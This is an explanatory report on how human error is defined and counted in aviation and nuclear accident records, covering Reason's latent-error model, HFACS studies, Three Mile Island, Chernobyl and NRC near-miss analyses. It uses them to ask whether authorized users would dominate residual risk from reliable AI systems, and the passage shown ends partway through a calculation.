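# Human error in accident records after automation matured, and what it implies for authorized users of AI

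## What counts as human error, and who is an authorized user?

Human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or from what the job required. In accident records it is also a category, under which investigators file some of the causes they find. Engineers have made aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants far more reliable than they were two generations ago, and investigators now put a large part of the remaining accidents in this category. In aviation the usual figure is 70 to 80 percent, which *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) gives for both civil and military flying. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) calls human rather than technical failures the greatest danger to complex, hazardous systems.

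Something similar could happen with artificial intelligence. If developers build AI systems that seldom fail by themselves, and can even prove mathematically that some parts work as designed, the remaining harm might come mostly from ordinary people who use those systems with permission and make mistakes. The older industries are an obvious place to look for this pattern, but their figures are hard to interpret without knowing what investigators count as an error and whose errors they count.

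### Slips, mistakes and broken rules

*To Err is Human* (2000), an Institute of Medicine study of accidents in American health care, borrows Reason's scheme and sorts errors by whether the plan or its execution went wrong. A slip is a good plan carried out badly, as when a doctor means to write 1 mg and writes 10. A lapse is also a failure to carry out a good plan, but it happens in a person's memory, where nobody else can observe it. In a mistake, the person does what they planned but the plan is wrong, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the diagnosis was wrong. These terms do not rank errors by severity, and even a tenfold overdose can be a slip.

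Rule-breaking is harder to classify. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) defines an error as an unintentional departure from expected behavior, which excludes a worker who skips a step on purpose. Wiegmann and Shappell also separate errors from violations, which they define as willful disregard of the rules. But accident totals can include both. *Persistent Problem* (Rash, 2012) sorted a decade of US civil helicopter accidents that investigators had attributed to pilot error, and found that 83.4 percent were errors in the narrow sense and 7.9 percent were violations. A definition that matches the published figures therefore has to cover both, as long as the person meant no harm.

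Most people who break rules mean no harm. The Department of Energy describes a shift manager and a few supervisors at one of its production plants in the late 1980s who replaced a faulty pump themselves over a weekend. A startup date was close, and the normal work-control system had not provided a new pump. To get the plant running, they broke the rules on inspection, on worker certification and on which jobs belonged to union mechanics.

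### Active and latent errors

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, based his account of accidents on the distinction between active and latent errors. An active error is made by someone at the controls, such as a pilot, a train driver or a control-room worker, and its effect is immediate. A latent error happens earlier, in design, maintenance, procedures or management, and stays hidden until some event exposes it. For example, an engineer gets a calculation wrong, or a mechanic fits the wrong gasket, and nothing happens for years.

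An organizational factor is a feature of management, staffing, training, budget or regulation that contributed to an accident. It overlaps with latent error, which is something a particular person got wrong, but a factor such as short staffing may be a standing condition that several people chose for defensible reasons. Reason wrote in a later paper that the decisions that create hidden weaknesses in a system may be mistaken but need not be.

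The Institute of Medicine describes a case that shows how hard it can be to classify errors. A nurse a few weeks into her job set up three infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a programmed speed, for a heart operation. One was a slightly different model from those she had used before. The anesthesiologist normally checked the pumps, but he was running late from another operation, so he glanced at them and accepted her report. During surgery the patient's blood pressure rose. The anesthesiologist started a second drug, opened a closed clamp, dealt with an alarm on another line, and then found that one drug had been running freely into the patient. The team caught the overdose and the patient recovered.

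The hospital reviewed the case two weeks later and could not determine what had gone wrong. Someone had thrown the tubing away, and the pump tested fine. The anesthesiologist was sure that the nurse had inserted the tubing wrongly, and the nurse thought that the anesthesiologist had failed to check it. Neither knew whether a pump could have built-in protection against free flow. The Institute of Medicine added several latent failures: three devices running in parallel with many setup steps each, no standard checklist between nurse and anesthesiologist, possibly a crowded schedule, and possibly thin training for new staff. Anyone required to record a single cause could have defended "nurse," "anesthesiologist," "equipment" or "management."

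### How layered defenses fail

Reason, who died in February 2025, is best known for what others named the Swiss cheese model. Flight Safety Australia credits him with changing aviation safety through it. He argued against what he called the person approach, which attributes accidents to the carelessness or forgetfulness of whoever was nearest and responds with blame and retraining.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), the version written for doctors, describes a hazardous system as having many layers of defense, including engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people, and procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, but the holes open, close and move. A hole in one layer usually does no harm. An accident happens only when holes in many layers line up for a moment and let the hazard through. Active errors open holes briefly. Latent conditions can hold one open for years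 (an alarm nobody trusts, a procedure nobody can follow), and they also create the fatigue and time pressure in which people at the controls make errors.

The arithmetic behind layers is simple, and it depends on an assumption. The Department of Energy gives the example of a technician whose work a supervisor checks. Say that each fails once in a thousand times. If the two failures are independent, both happen together once in a million:

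1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If the supervisor decides that the technician is competent and stops looking closely, the second layer is gone and the chance of an uncaught error returns to one in a thousand. (Human reliability analysis is the set of methods for estimating how often people will fail at a defined task.) A machine can weaken a human layer in the same way. In the Department of Energy's example, a train driver relies on the automatic warning signal and watches the track less. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, is another such failure. An organizational factor such as understaffing is dangerous for a related reason. It can tire the technician and the supervisor on the same night, and their error probabilities should then not be multiplied.

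Reason's own examples were disasters of the 1980s. One was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The active error was leaving harbor with the bow doors open. Reason also listed the conditions behind it. The crew was overworked and too small, management pressed hard to meet the docking schedule at Dover, and an unusually high tide at an unsuitable dock had left the ship trimmed nose-down. He traced such conditions back through the operations and training departments to the senior people who divide money and time between production and safety. Poor training can produce an endless variety of errors, so fixing it prevents a whole class of them, while disciplining one sailor prevents almost none.

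Reason's figures came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. He concluded that people had created at least 92 percent of those causes but that operators had initiated only about 8 percent. The institute's analysts had classed 52 percent as "human performance problems", and adding faults of design (33 percent) and manufacturing (7 percent) gives 92. Reason did not show how he reached 8 percent, but it equals the share of all causes that the analysts had labeled failure to follow procedures, a category within human performance problems. The human contribution is therefore 8, 52 or 92 percent, depending on which causes one counts.

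In 1990 he compared latent failures to germs lying dormant in a body, but admitted that the comparison was "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if investigators could find latent failures only after an accident. Any large organization has short staffing or a bad manual somewhere, and investigators looking back will connect it to whatever went wrong. By 2000 he was confident that people could find and fix latent conditions beforehand. Either way, the model an investigator starts from matters. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes the domino model of the 1930s, which pictured an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concerned the person.

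### Whose error it is

An authorized user is a person with legitimate access who uses a system without intending harm. In the hospital case, the nurse and the anesthesiologist were authorized users of the pumps, the engineers who designed the pumps were developers, and the bioengineering staff who tested the pump afterward were maintainers. An intruder who tampered with the dose would have been an attacker. A nurse who overdosed a patient on purpose would have been a deliberate misuser rather than an authorized user, despite her legitimate access. The supervisors who changed the pump without permission were still authorized users because they meant no harm.

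These are roles, and one person can move between them. Someone who writes the standing instructions for a company's AI assistant in the morning is helping to develop it, and an error in those instructions is latent. If the same person uses the assistant in the afternoon and accepts a wrong answer, that is an active error. An operator, meaning a person whose job is to run the system, is also an authorized user, but many authorized users are not operators. A clerk who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, for example, has permission to use it but no duty to run it.

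Published figures use different definitions of human error. The National Academies count errors by flight crews, maintenance staff, air traffic controllers and others with a direct effect on flight safety. Rash's headline figure for helicopters counts only pilot error, which accounted for 69 percent of 1,653 accidents from 2001 through 2010. Maintenance error accounted for another 4 percent, and manufacturers, ground crews and control towers together for less than 1 percent. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argued that every accident is due to human error, because someone, usually a manager, decides what to do, a designer decides how, and an operator does it. It added that the operator, at the end of the chain, often gets all the blame. A claim about authorized users needs a narrower definition, because under this one no accident could count as evidence against it.

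### Component proofs and safety cases

A component proof is a mathematical demonstration that one part of a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the part must do, under stated assumptions. For an infusion pump, engineers might prove that the control software never commands a flow above the programmed limit, assuming that the flow sensor reads correctly. Unlike a test, which samples some situations, the proof covers every situation the assumptions allow, though it does not show that the nurse programmed the right limit. A safety case is a broader, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim such as "this pump is safe for use in operating rooms," breaks it into smaller claims about software, hardware, training and maintenance, and supports each with component proofs, tests or operating experience.

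### Share and rate

The human share of accidents is the fraction that have a human cause. The human rate is the number of those accidents per flight, reactor-year or use. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that equipment causes 8 accidents per million uses of some machine and people cause 2, so the human share is 20 percent. Years later equipment causes 0.2 per million and people cause 0.8. The human share is now 80 percent, although the human rate has fallen by 60 percent and the total accident rate has fallen by 90 percent.

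With *h* for the human rate and *e* for the equipment rate, the share is *h* / (*h* + *e*). Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a single share fits many histories. The figures in this table are all invented, in accidents per million uses:

| | Equipment | People | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Later, human rate down 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
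| Later, human rate unchanged | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Later, human rate doubled | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Someone who knows only that people cause 80 percent of accidents cannot tell which of the last three rows describes the world.

Real figures raise the same difficulty. Wiegmann and Shappell report that aviation accidents due solely to mechanical failure fell markedly over forty years, while those due at least partly to human error fell much more slowly. That difference is enough to raise the human share even if no pilot got worse. They add that the rate of human-error accidents had been roughly flat in the last several years. Rash's article has "no decrease in pilot error" in its subtitle, but he also writes that the annual helicopter accident rate fell and then leveled off. If the pilots' share held steady while the overall rate fell, accidents from pilot error became rarer too.

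The share of accidents attributed to human error can still help people decide whether to spend money on better equipment. In the second row of the table, perfect equipment would prevent only a fifth of the remaining accidents. But that holds only if each accident has one cause, and Reason rejects that assumption. In a hypothetical set of ten accidents, eight involve an operator's error and six involve an equipment fault, with four involving both. The human share is 80 percent, yet perfect equipment would have prevented six of the ten.

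### The question

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the other sources have been reduced. Does reliable machinery leave people as the main source of residual accident risk, and would the same happen with AI?

Reason held that managers can moderate human fallibility but never eliminate it. If he was right, and engineers keep improving the equipment, the human share of accidents must climb toward 100 percent, however small the total becomes. A high human share among future AI accidents would therefore show very little by itself. The harder questions are how often authorized users of a reliable AI system would cause harm, whether that rate would fall as in the second row of the table or rise as in the last, and how much of the harm would trace back to developers and managers who made the users' errors likely.

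## How did human causes come to dominate the aviation record?

Wiegmann and Shappell began their 2001 study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, by putting the human share of accidents at 70 to 80 percent. They did not measure this figure but cited Yacavone (1993), O'Hare and three co-authors (1994), and a 1999 paper of their own. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, a 2006 FAA study by Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, put the share at 60 to 80 percent and cited a 1996 paper by Shappell and Wiegmann. *Internal and external risk factors analysis on pilot precondition in Indonesia* still gives 70 to 80 percent, and applies it to serious incidents as well as accidents.

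These figures include every accident that human error caused at least in part. If an engine fails and the crew then shuts down the wrong one, the accident counts as human-caused. Only accidents in which investigators found no human error count as purely mechanical, so the human share is as large as the evidence allows.

The claim that purely mechanical accidents fell much faster than those involving people also goes back to the 1996 paper. Wiegmann and Shappell could not check it in their 2001 study, because they had excluded accidents due solely to catastrophic failure, maintenance error or unavoidable weather, but they did offer an explanation. After a mechanical failure, investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and metallurgical tests, and they enter the results in a database with well-defined categories. Analysts can then see which problems recur, and regulators and manufacturers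 pay for research on them. After a crew error, the evidence is less concrete, and the database records what the crew did but seldom why, so research funding tends to follow intuition or fashion. If that is right, mechanical accidents became rare partly because engineers could learn more from each one.

### How investigators' findings become categories

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) was an attempt to give human error an equally orderly database. Its developers built it for the US Navy and Marine Corps. It has four levels and draws on Reason's distinction between active and latent errors.

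Unsafe acts are the crew's errors and violations. Skill-based errors, such as skipping a checklist item, happen in actions so practiced that they need little thought. Decision errors come from a wrong plan, and perceptual errors from misjudging something, such as height at night. Preconditions are the circumstances of the act, such as fatigue, disorientation or poor crew coordination, and the 2006 version adds weather and equipment design. Unsafe supervision covers middle managers who schedule flights badly or leave a known problem uncorrected. Organizational influences cover senior managers' decisions about budgets, procedures and oversight.

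In a hypothetical accident, a charter pilot who is allowed to fly only by sight deliberately enters cloud, becomes disoriented, lets the aircraft get too slow and crashes. His company had never checked how its pilots handled bad weather. A coder would record a violation for entering the cloud, a skill-based error for the loss of airspeed, two preconditions (the cloud and the disorientation) and an organizational influence for the missing oversight. The accident counts once in each category, so the categories' percentages add up to more than 100.

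The coders worked only from the causes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US aviation accidents, listed in its reports. The FAA researchers did not allow them to add others, so if the NTSB had not mentioned the charter company's oversight, the coder could not have recorded it.

For the 2001 study, a psychologist and a commercial pilot coded each cause separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the 2006 study, Shappell and colleagues trained six flight instructors for about 16 hours and gave each accident to at least two of them. The instructors agreed more than 85 percent of the time, a figure not corrected for chance. Human factors specialists then reviewed the codes and changed fewer than 5 percent. Trained people can therefore label a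 listed cause consistently, but these checks did not test whether investigators had listed the right causes.

### The FAA studies

Wiegmann and Shappell coded 119 accidents from 1990 through 1996, all involving scheduled US carriers and all due at least partly to the aircrew. Shappell and colleagues coded 1,020 accidents from 1990 through 2002 that involved error by aircrew or supervisors. These are the percentages of accidents with at least one instance of each category:

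| | 2001 study (119 accidents) | 2006 study (1,020 accidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based errors | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Decision errors | 28.6% | 36.7% |
| Violations | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Perceptual errors | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| Poor crew coordination | 29.4% | 10.7% |
| Inadequate supervision | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Organizational procedures and oversight | 8.4% | 4.9% |

Only the 2006 study yields a human share, because no other study also counted the accidents without such errors. Error by crews or supervisors figured in 68 percent of its 1,516 accidents. The share was 45 percent for airlines and 75 percent for commuter carriers and air taxis, which are mostly smaller operations and often have a single pilot. These small operators had 839 of the 1,020 accidents involving such errors, so the 68 percent mostly reflects their record.

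About half of the small operators' accidents happened at night, at twilight or in poor weather, and violations were far more common in those accidents than in clear daylight. Half of the fatal accidents in poor visibility involved at least one violation, most often a pilot flying by sight who deliberately entered cloud, as in the invented example above.

In Shappell and colleagues' yearly counts, the share of accidents involving error by crews or supervisors fell from 72 percent (413 of 570) in 1990 through 1994 to 61 percent (360 of 588) in 1998 through 2002. Some of that fall probably comes from a change in the mix of accidents, since airline accidents involve human error less often, and airlines accounted for 13 percent of the human-error accidents in the early years and 22 percent in the late ones.

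Supervisors and senior managers seldom appear in either study. In the 2001 study, they were factors in only 16 percent of the aircrew-related accidents. Wiegmann and Shappell offered two explanations: either Reason's latent failures matter less in commercial aviation than he thought, or they matter in most accidents but investigators rarely identify them. Shappell and colleagues leaned toward the second after comparing their results with Gaur's HFACS study of 48 civil accidents in India, which found organizational influences in 52 percent and unsafe supervision in 25 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because Indian airlines may have had worse management.

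### Airline pilots from 1983 through 2002

In *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) studied two decades of US airline accidents and divided the number of accidents by the number of flights, which gives rates as well as shares. The NTSB had recorded 604 accidents on domestic airline flights, excluding terrorism and crime, and 558 of them had enough information to use. The paper calls them "mishaps" because many were not crashes. The NTSB's definition of an accident also includes a passenger being seriously hurt in turbulence or a ground worker being struck by a propeller. One experienced commercial pilot read all the records and marked each mishap that involved pilot error. The rates below are per 10 million flights.

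| | 1983–87 | 1988–92 | 1993–97 | 1998–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pilot error | 14.2 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Without pilot error | 19.8 | 17.9 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| All mishaps | 34.0 | 28.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Pilot share | 42% | 36% | 31% | 25% |

Mishaps involving pilot error numbered 46 in the first period and 47 in the last, but the number of flights grew by about 70 percent, so the rate per flight fell. The rate of mishaps involving a poor decision fell by 71 percent, mostly because pilots made better decisions about weather. The rate for poor cooperation within the crew fell by 68 percent, while the rate for carelessness, such as skipping a checklist item, showed no trend. Baker and colleagues credited the improvement partly to cockpit displays that show pilots the weather and their position, and partly to training in teamwork, but they did not test either explanation.

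The rise in mishaps without pilot error happened mainly on the ground. Mishaps to stationary aircraft rose from 2.5 to 6.0 per 10 million flights, and mishaps during pushback, when a tug moves the aircraft away from the gate, rose from none to 3.1. The combined increase of 6.6 is more than the whole increase in mishaps without pilot error. Typical cases were a service vehicle hitting a parked aircraft and jet blast knocking over a worker.

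Mechanical failure does not explain the growing share of mishaps without pilot error. It played a role in 21 percent of mishaps over the two decades, with no significant trend. Baker and colleagues pointed out that other people could still have made errors when the pilot had not, and they suspected that ground staff and air traffic controllers were involved more often as airports became crowded. The share of mishaps involving pilot error fell in their study, but the share involving error by anyone may not have.

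The pilot share fell both because pilots flew better and because there were more mishaps on the ground. If the rate of mishaps without pilot error had stayed at 19.8, better flying alone would have lowered the pilot share from 42 to 30 percent.

### Why the percentages differ

Much of the difference between Baker and colleagues' 25 percent and the FAA researchers' 68 percent comes from the studies covering different parts of aviation. Baker and colleagues studied only airlines, and the comparable FAA figure is 45 percent. The periods also differ, but from 1988 through 2002, close to the FAA study's years, pilot error figured in 134 of the 448 airline mishaps. That is 30 percent, still 15 points below the FAA figure for airlines.

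Shappell and colleagues and Baker and colleagues used the same agency's records and found similar numbers of airline accidents, but they attributed different numbers to error. Shappell's 45 percent share implies about 400 accidents in 13 years, or 31 a year, and Baker had 30 a year. The FAA coders found human error in about 14 accidents a year, while Baker's coder found pilot error in about 9.

Part of the reason is that the FAA researchers also counted supervisors. They recorded 43 findings about supervision or organization in their airline accidents. Even if each had come from a separate accident in which the crew did nothing wrong, removing those accidents would leave 138 and a share of 34 percent, still above 30. The crew had often erred as well, so the broader definition probably explains less of the difference than this calculation suggests. The rest must come largely from judgment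 about what counts as a pilot's error.

Wiegmann and Shappell described the rate of human-error accidents as roughly constant in recent years, while Baker and colleagues reported a 40 percent fall in pilot-error mishaps. These trends are easier to reconcile because the largest drop in Baker and colleagues' table came between the first two periods, before most of the years in the FAA studies. Between 1988–92 and 1998–2002, the rate fell only from 10.2 to 8.5, or 17 percent. Baker and colleagues also noted that the seven years in the 2001 study were too few to show a trend easily.

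Purely mechanical accidents could have fallen steeply over forty years and still show no trend after 1983 if engineers had made most of their gains by then. That would fit the old account of how human causes came to dominate the record, but only for the decades before Baker's data begin. In the two decades that she and her colleagues measured, pilots improved and mechanical failures did not become noticeably rarer.

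### Current accident rates

The studies above stop in 2002. Good figures on airliner accident rates exist for recent years, but the main annual reports exclude different things. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal. The 2024 rate was 1.42 and the five-year average was 1.27. The fatal accident rate fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

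Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* gives much lower figures for 2025, with 0.09 fatal accidents and 0.17 hull losses per million flights. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. Airbus counts only flights that earn revenue, on jets that carry more than 40 passengers or cargo versions of those jets. IATA also includes turboprops, which had four of the eight fatal accidents.

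Airbus leaves out any accident whose cause investigators have not yet classified, so its figures omit the worst of the year, the June crash of an Air India Boeing 787 that killed 260 people. Including that crash would bring the fatal rate to about 0.11. Both organizations exclude business jets, military operations and test flights, and Airbus also excludes sabotage and suicide.

These rates are not comparable with Baker's 33.7 per 10 million flights (3.4 per million), because IATA counts an accident only if someone dies or the aircraft suffers major damage. Its total leaves out a passenger who breaks a leg in turbulence, for example. Since 2005, IATA's threshold for major damage has been 1 million dollars, or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value if that is lower. With inflation, less and less serious damage reaches the threshold, which adds accidents to the count, and IATA warns that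 this hides some of the improvement.

Neither rate separates human from mechanical causes. The worldwide share of accidents attributed to human causes would be hard to measure reliably, because an accident without an investigation report has no official cause to code. IATA found that states had completed only 63 percent of the reports they owed for accidents from 2019 through 2023. In Africa the figure was 19 percent.

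### The 2025 Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB investigated for a year and published its conclusions in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, a report of nearly 400 pages (Skores, *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*). The board's chairwoman presented the report's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

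One controller was handling both the airplanes and the helicopters. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to a different runway, but reception was poor and the crew did not hear the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. It was dark, and the jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south.

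About 20 seconds before the collision, just after an automatic conflict alert, the controller asked the crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the instruction. The instructor again said they had the jet in sight.

This accident would have entries at every level of HFACS. The helicopter crew had accepted responsibility for avoiding the jet but flew into it. Among the preconditions, the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequency 90 seconds before the collision, and he had already felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten. Pilots had avoided other traffic on their own so often at this airport that he expected them to do it again. At the supervisory level, the tower had enough staff to give the helicopters their own controller, but the supervisor kept the two positions combined.

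The NTSB's statement of probable cause, quoted in AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026), begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the route let helicopters fly directly beneath descending airliners, and some helicopter operators wrongly believed that the published altitudes kept the two apart. Airline pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes that crossed their approach. The Army had no program for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews routinely flew above the permitted altitude. The board made 33 recommendations to the FAA and 8 to the Army.

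The investigators found no mechanical failure on either aircraft. The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but at low altitude it withholds its strongest warnings, which tell pilots how to maneuver. A system that used position broadcasts from other aircraft could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Anyone counting accidents due at least partly to human error would include this one, but a researcher who counted only errors by airline pilots, as Baker's coder probably would have, might well leave it out.

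People had seen the danger before this accident, whereas Reason had worried that latent failures might be visible only afterward. The FAA had data on repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, and local controllers and helicopter operators had raised concerns about where helicopter and airplane paths crossed. The NTSB found that the agency had neither analyzed the data sufficiently nor acted on the warnings.

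## What does the nuclear record show about operators and organizations?

Nuclear power has had too few accidents for anyone to compute shares and rates the way Baker and colleagues did for airlines. Its record consists of studies of near misses and long investigations into a handful of accidents. These usually look further into design and management than aviation reports do, so they reveal more about the causes of the operators' errors.

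### Three Mile Island

The accident at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, began around 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. In this kind of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water, the feedwater, boils into steam that drives the turbine. The feedwater pumps stopped. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the safety system shut down the turbine and the generator within two seconds. The reactor's cooling water could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded. Its pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 more than normal, and a relief valve opened to let some of the water out.

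The President's Commission, which investigated the accident in 1979, found that the valve had opened as expected but failed to close when the pressure fell, so cooling water kept escaping through it. A control room light was supposed to tell the operators about the valve, but it showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close. The system had, so the light indicated nothing wrong.

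The backup feedwater pumps started automatically, but valves on both of their lines were closed, which the plant's license forbade. According to an incident summary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, staff had failed to reset the backup system correctly after a test a few days earlier. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running but did not notice the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The operators did not open the valves for eight minutes.

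Meanwhile the reactor's water was boiling. Steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, so its gauge showed plenty of water. The operators had learned never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling the reactor. More than two hours went by before someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one. By then much of the core was uncovered, and about half of it eventually melted.

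The commission concluded that equipment failures started the accident and kept the operators from recognizing the plant's condition, and that their training had left them unprepared. But it also found that their wrong decisions turned "what should have been a minor incident" into a serious accident.

The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the President's Commission found that the company had installed the indicator light in response. The company had known about the danger and fixed it badly. It also believed that the water had reached its boiling point in an incident the year before, but it did not emphasize the danger to the operators. The commission thought that timely attention to such warnings would probably have prevented the accident.

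The operators' active errors were missing the lights and cutting back the emergency pumps. The closed valves, the misleading light and the poor training were latent errors. An investigator could fairly blame the operators, because the reactor would have survived if they had left the emergency pumps alone. But a light wired to the valve itself might have shown them the leak in the first minute. The accident led the American industry to rebuild its training and emergency procedures.

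### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, the crew of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was running a safety test. The plant's managers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a power failure could briefly keep the cooling pumps running. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the plant had tried the test the year before, but the turbine's power had run down too quickly. The plan, as Nuclear Engineering International describes it, was to reduce the reactor to about 30 percent of full power and isolate the emergency cooling system. During the test, a runaway power surge destroyed the reactor.

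Four months later, leading Soviet scientists and engineers presented their explanation at a meeting in Vienna. They said the accident had resulted from an unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators and by the people who had authorized the test. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used this explanation to write the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The Soviet explanation became a common view. *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences* attributes the disaster to "an almost incredible series of errors" that began a day before the explosion.

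The advisory group revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. It explained that in 1986 it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to construct another. It had also lacked the evidence to judge whether the rules the operators broke suited the reactor. Since then, two Soviet committees had reported, and experts in several countries had published new calculations.

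The new report gave much more weight to the reactor's design. When water in the core turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up, producing more heat and therefore more steam. According to the design documents, steam would slow the reaction in normal operation, whether the fuel was fresh or used. Later calculations showed that this was true with fresh fuel, but that the effect reversed as the fuel aged, and by the time of the test extra steam increased the power.

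The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl could initially speed up the reaction in part of the core. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that sustain the reaction. At Chernobyl, full insertion took 18 seconds, and most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below them. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When a rod came down from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the reaction there sped up.

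The operators also had poor information. They needed to know how much control the rods still had in reserve, but the computer that calculated this was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements. At low power, with two of the control systems switched off, they had no instruments inside the core. They might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, relying mostly on experience and intuition, and they had little or no experience of the reactor's condition that night.

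The IAEA's Director General wrote in the foreword that unclear responsibilities, failure to learn from operating experience, and poor communication among designers, manufacturers, operators and regulators were critical to the accident. He added that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, which included the need for better operator training and control-room design. The report also discusses a lack of safety culture, the shared values and habits that give safety priority in an organization.

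The revision did not clear the operators. In its published description of INSAG-7, the IAEA still stands by the 1986 report's general conclusions about the accident's causes. But the emphasis changed a great deal in six years. Outsiders had learned more about the reactor, though nobody had discovered a new action by the crew. The first account came from representatives of the state that had designed, operated and regulated the reactor, and that state had an interest in blaming a few employees. A researcher who coded the accident from the 1986 report would probably have recorded mostly violations.

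Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, had supervised the test. A Soviet court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he served three. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, argued that even the new report was inaccurate. He objected, for example, to the claim that the high flow of cooling water had made the water start boiling at the very bottom of the core and made the flow unstable. He said he had told the IAEA in 1987 that this was false. Dyatlov had a reason to shift the blame, but others can check his objection about the physics without trusting him.

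### Thirty-seven near misses in the United States

The most detailed count of errors at American plants is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, published in 2002. Analysts at a federal laboratory in Idaho studied 48 events from a program that looks for precursors, which are events that made damage to a reactor core more likely but did not cause it. Each event had raised the estimated chance of core damage to more than 1 in 100,000. Nearly all happened from 1992 through 1997, and the analysts added one from 1999 and one from 2000 because they seemed relevant.

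The analysts dropped 11 of the 48 events because they found no human action among the root causes. In the other 37, they found 270 human errors, of which 220 were latent and 50 were active. Each of these 37 events involved several errors, and half involved five or more.

| | Errors | Latent | Active | Events with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 72 | 31 | 41 | 54% |
| Design and design changes | 70 | 67 | 3 | 81% |
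| Maintenance | 58 | 54 | 4 | 76% |
| Failure to act on known problems or industry lessons | 33 | 33 | 0 | 41% |
| Procedures | 26 | 25 | 1 | 38% |
| Management and supervision | 11 | 10 | 1 | 30% |

Most of the active errors were in operations, but 31 of the 72 errors in operations were latent. The largest group of active errors, 14 of the 50, involved command and the assignment of staff. During a 1992 event at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, for example, workers at the hydroelectric station that supplied the plant's emergency power took actions that affected that power without telling Oconee's control room.

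The riskiest event happened at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in January 1996, when ice crystals formed in the cooling water and blocked the intake screens. Engineers had designed the warming line badly and had not properly checked their assumptions about when such ice would form. The plant had not responded to industry notices. Operators were slow to recognize the ice because they relied on the engineers' documents. Maintenance workers had also installed the packing in a backup pump incorrectly. The analysts estimated that the event raised the chance of core damage to about 1 in 190.

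Latent errors can accumulate over a plant's whole life, while operators have only a few minutes or hours to err during an event, so the ratio of four latent errors to one active error does not mean that designers and mechanics are four times as careless as operators. A later study, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Performance Characterization in the Reactor Oversight Process*, found a ratio of three to one in plant inspectors' reports. This offers some support for the pattern, but inspectors mostly examine equipment and paperwork, where latent errors are easier to find than active ones.

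### How the analysts arrived at 62 percent

The analysts also estimated how much of the added risk came from human error, for the 23 events that their computer models could handle. Let *B* be the plant's normal probability of core damage over some period, *E* the probability given everything that failed in the event, and *H* the probability given only the failures that people caused. The human contribution is

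(*H* − *B*) / (*E* − *B*)

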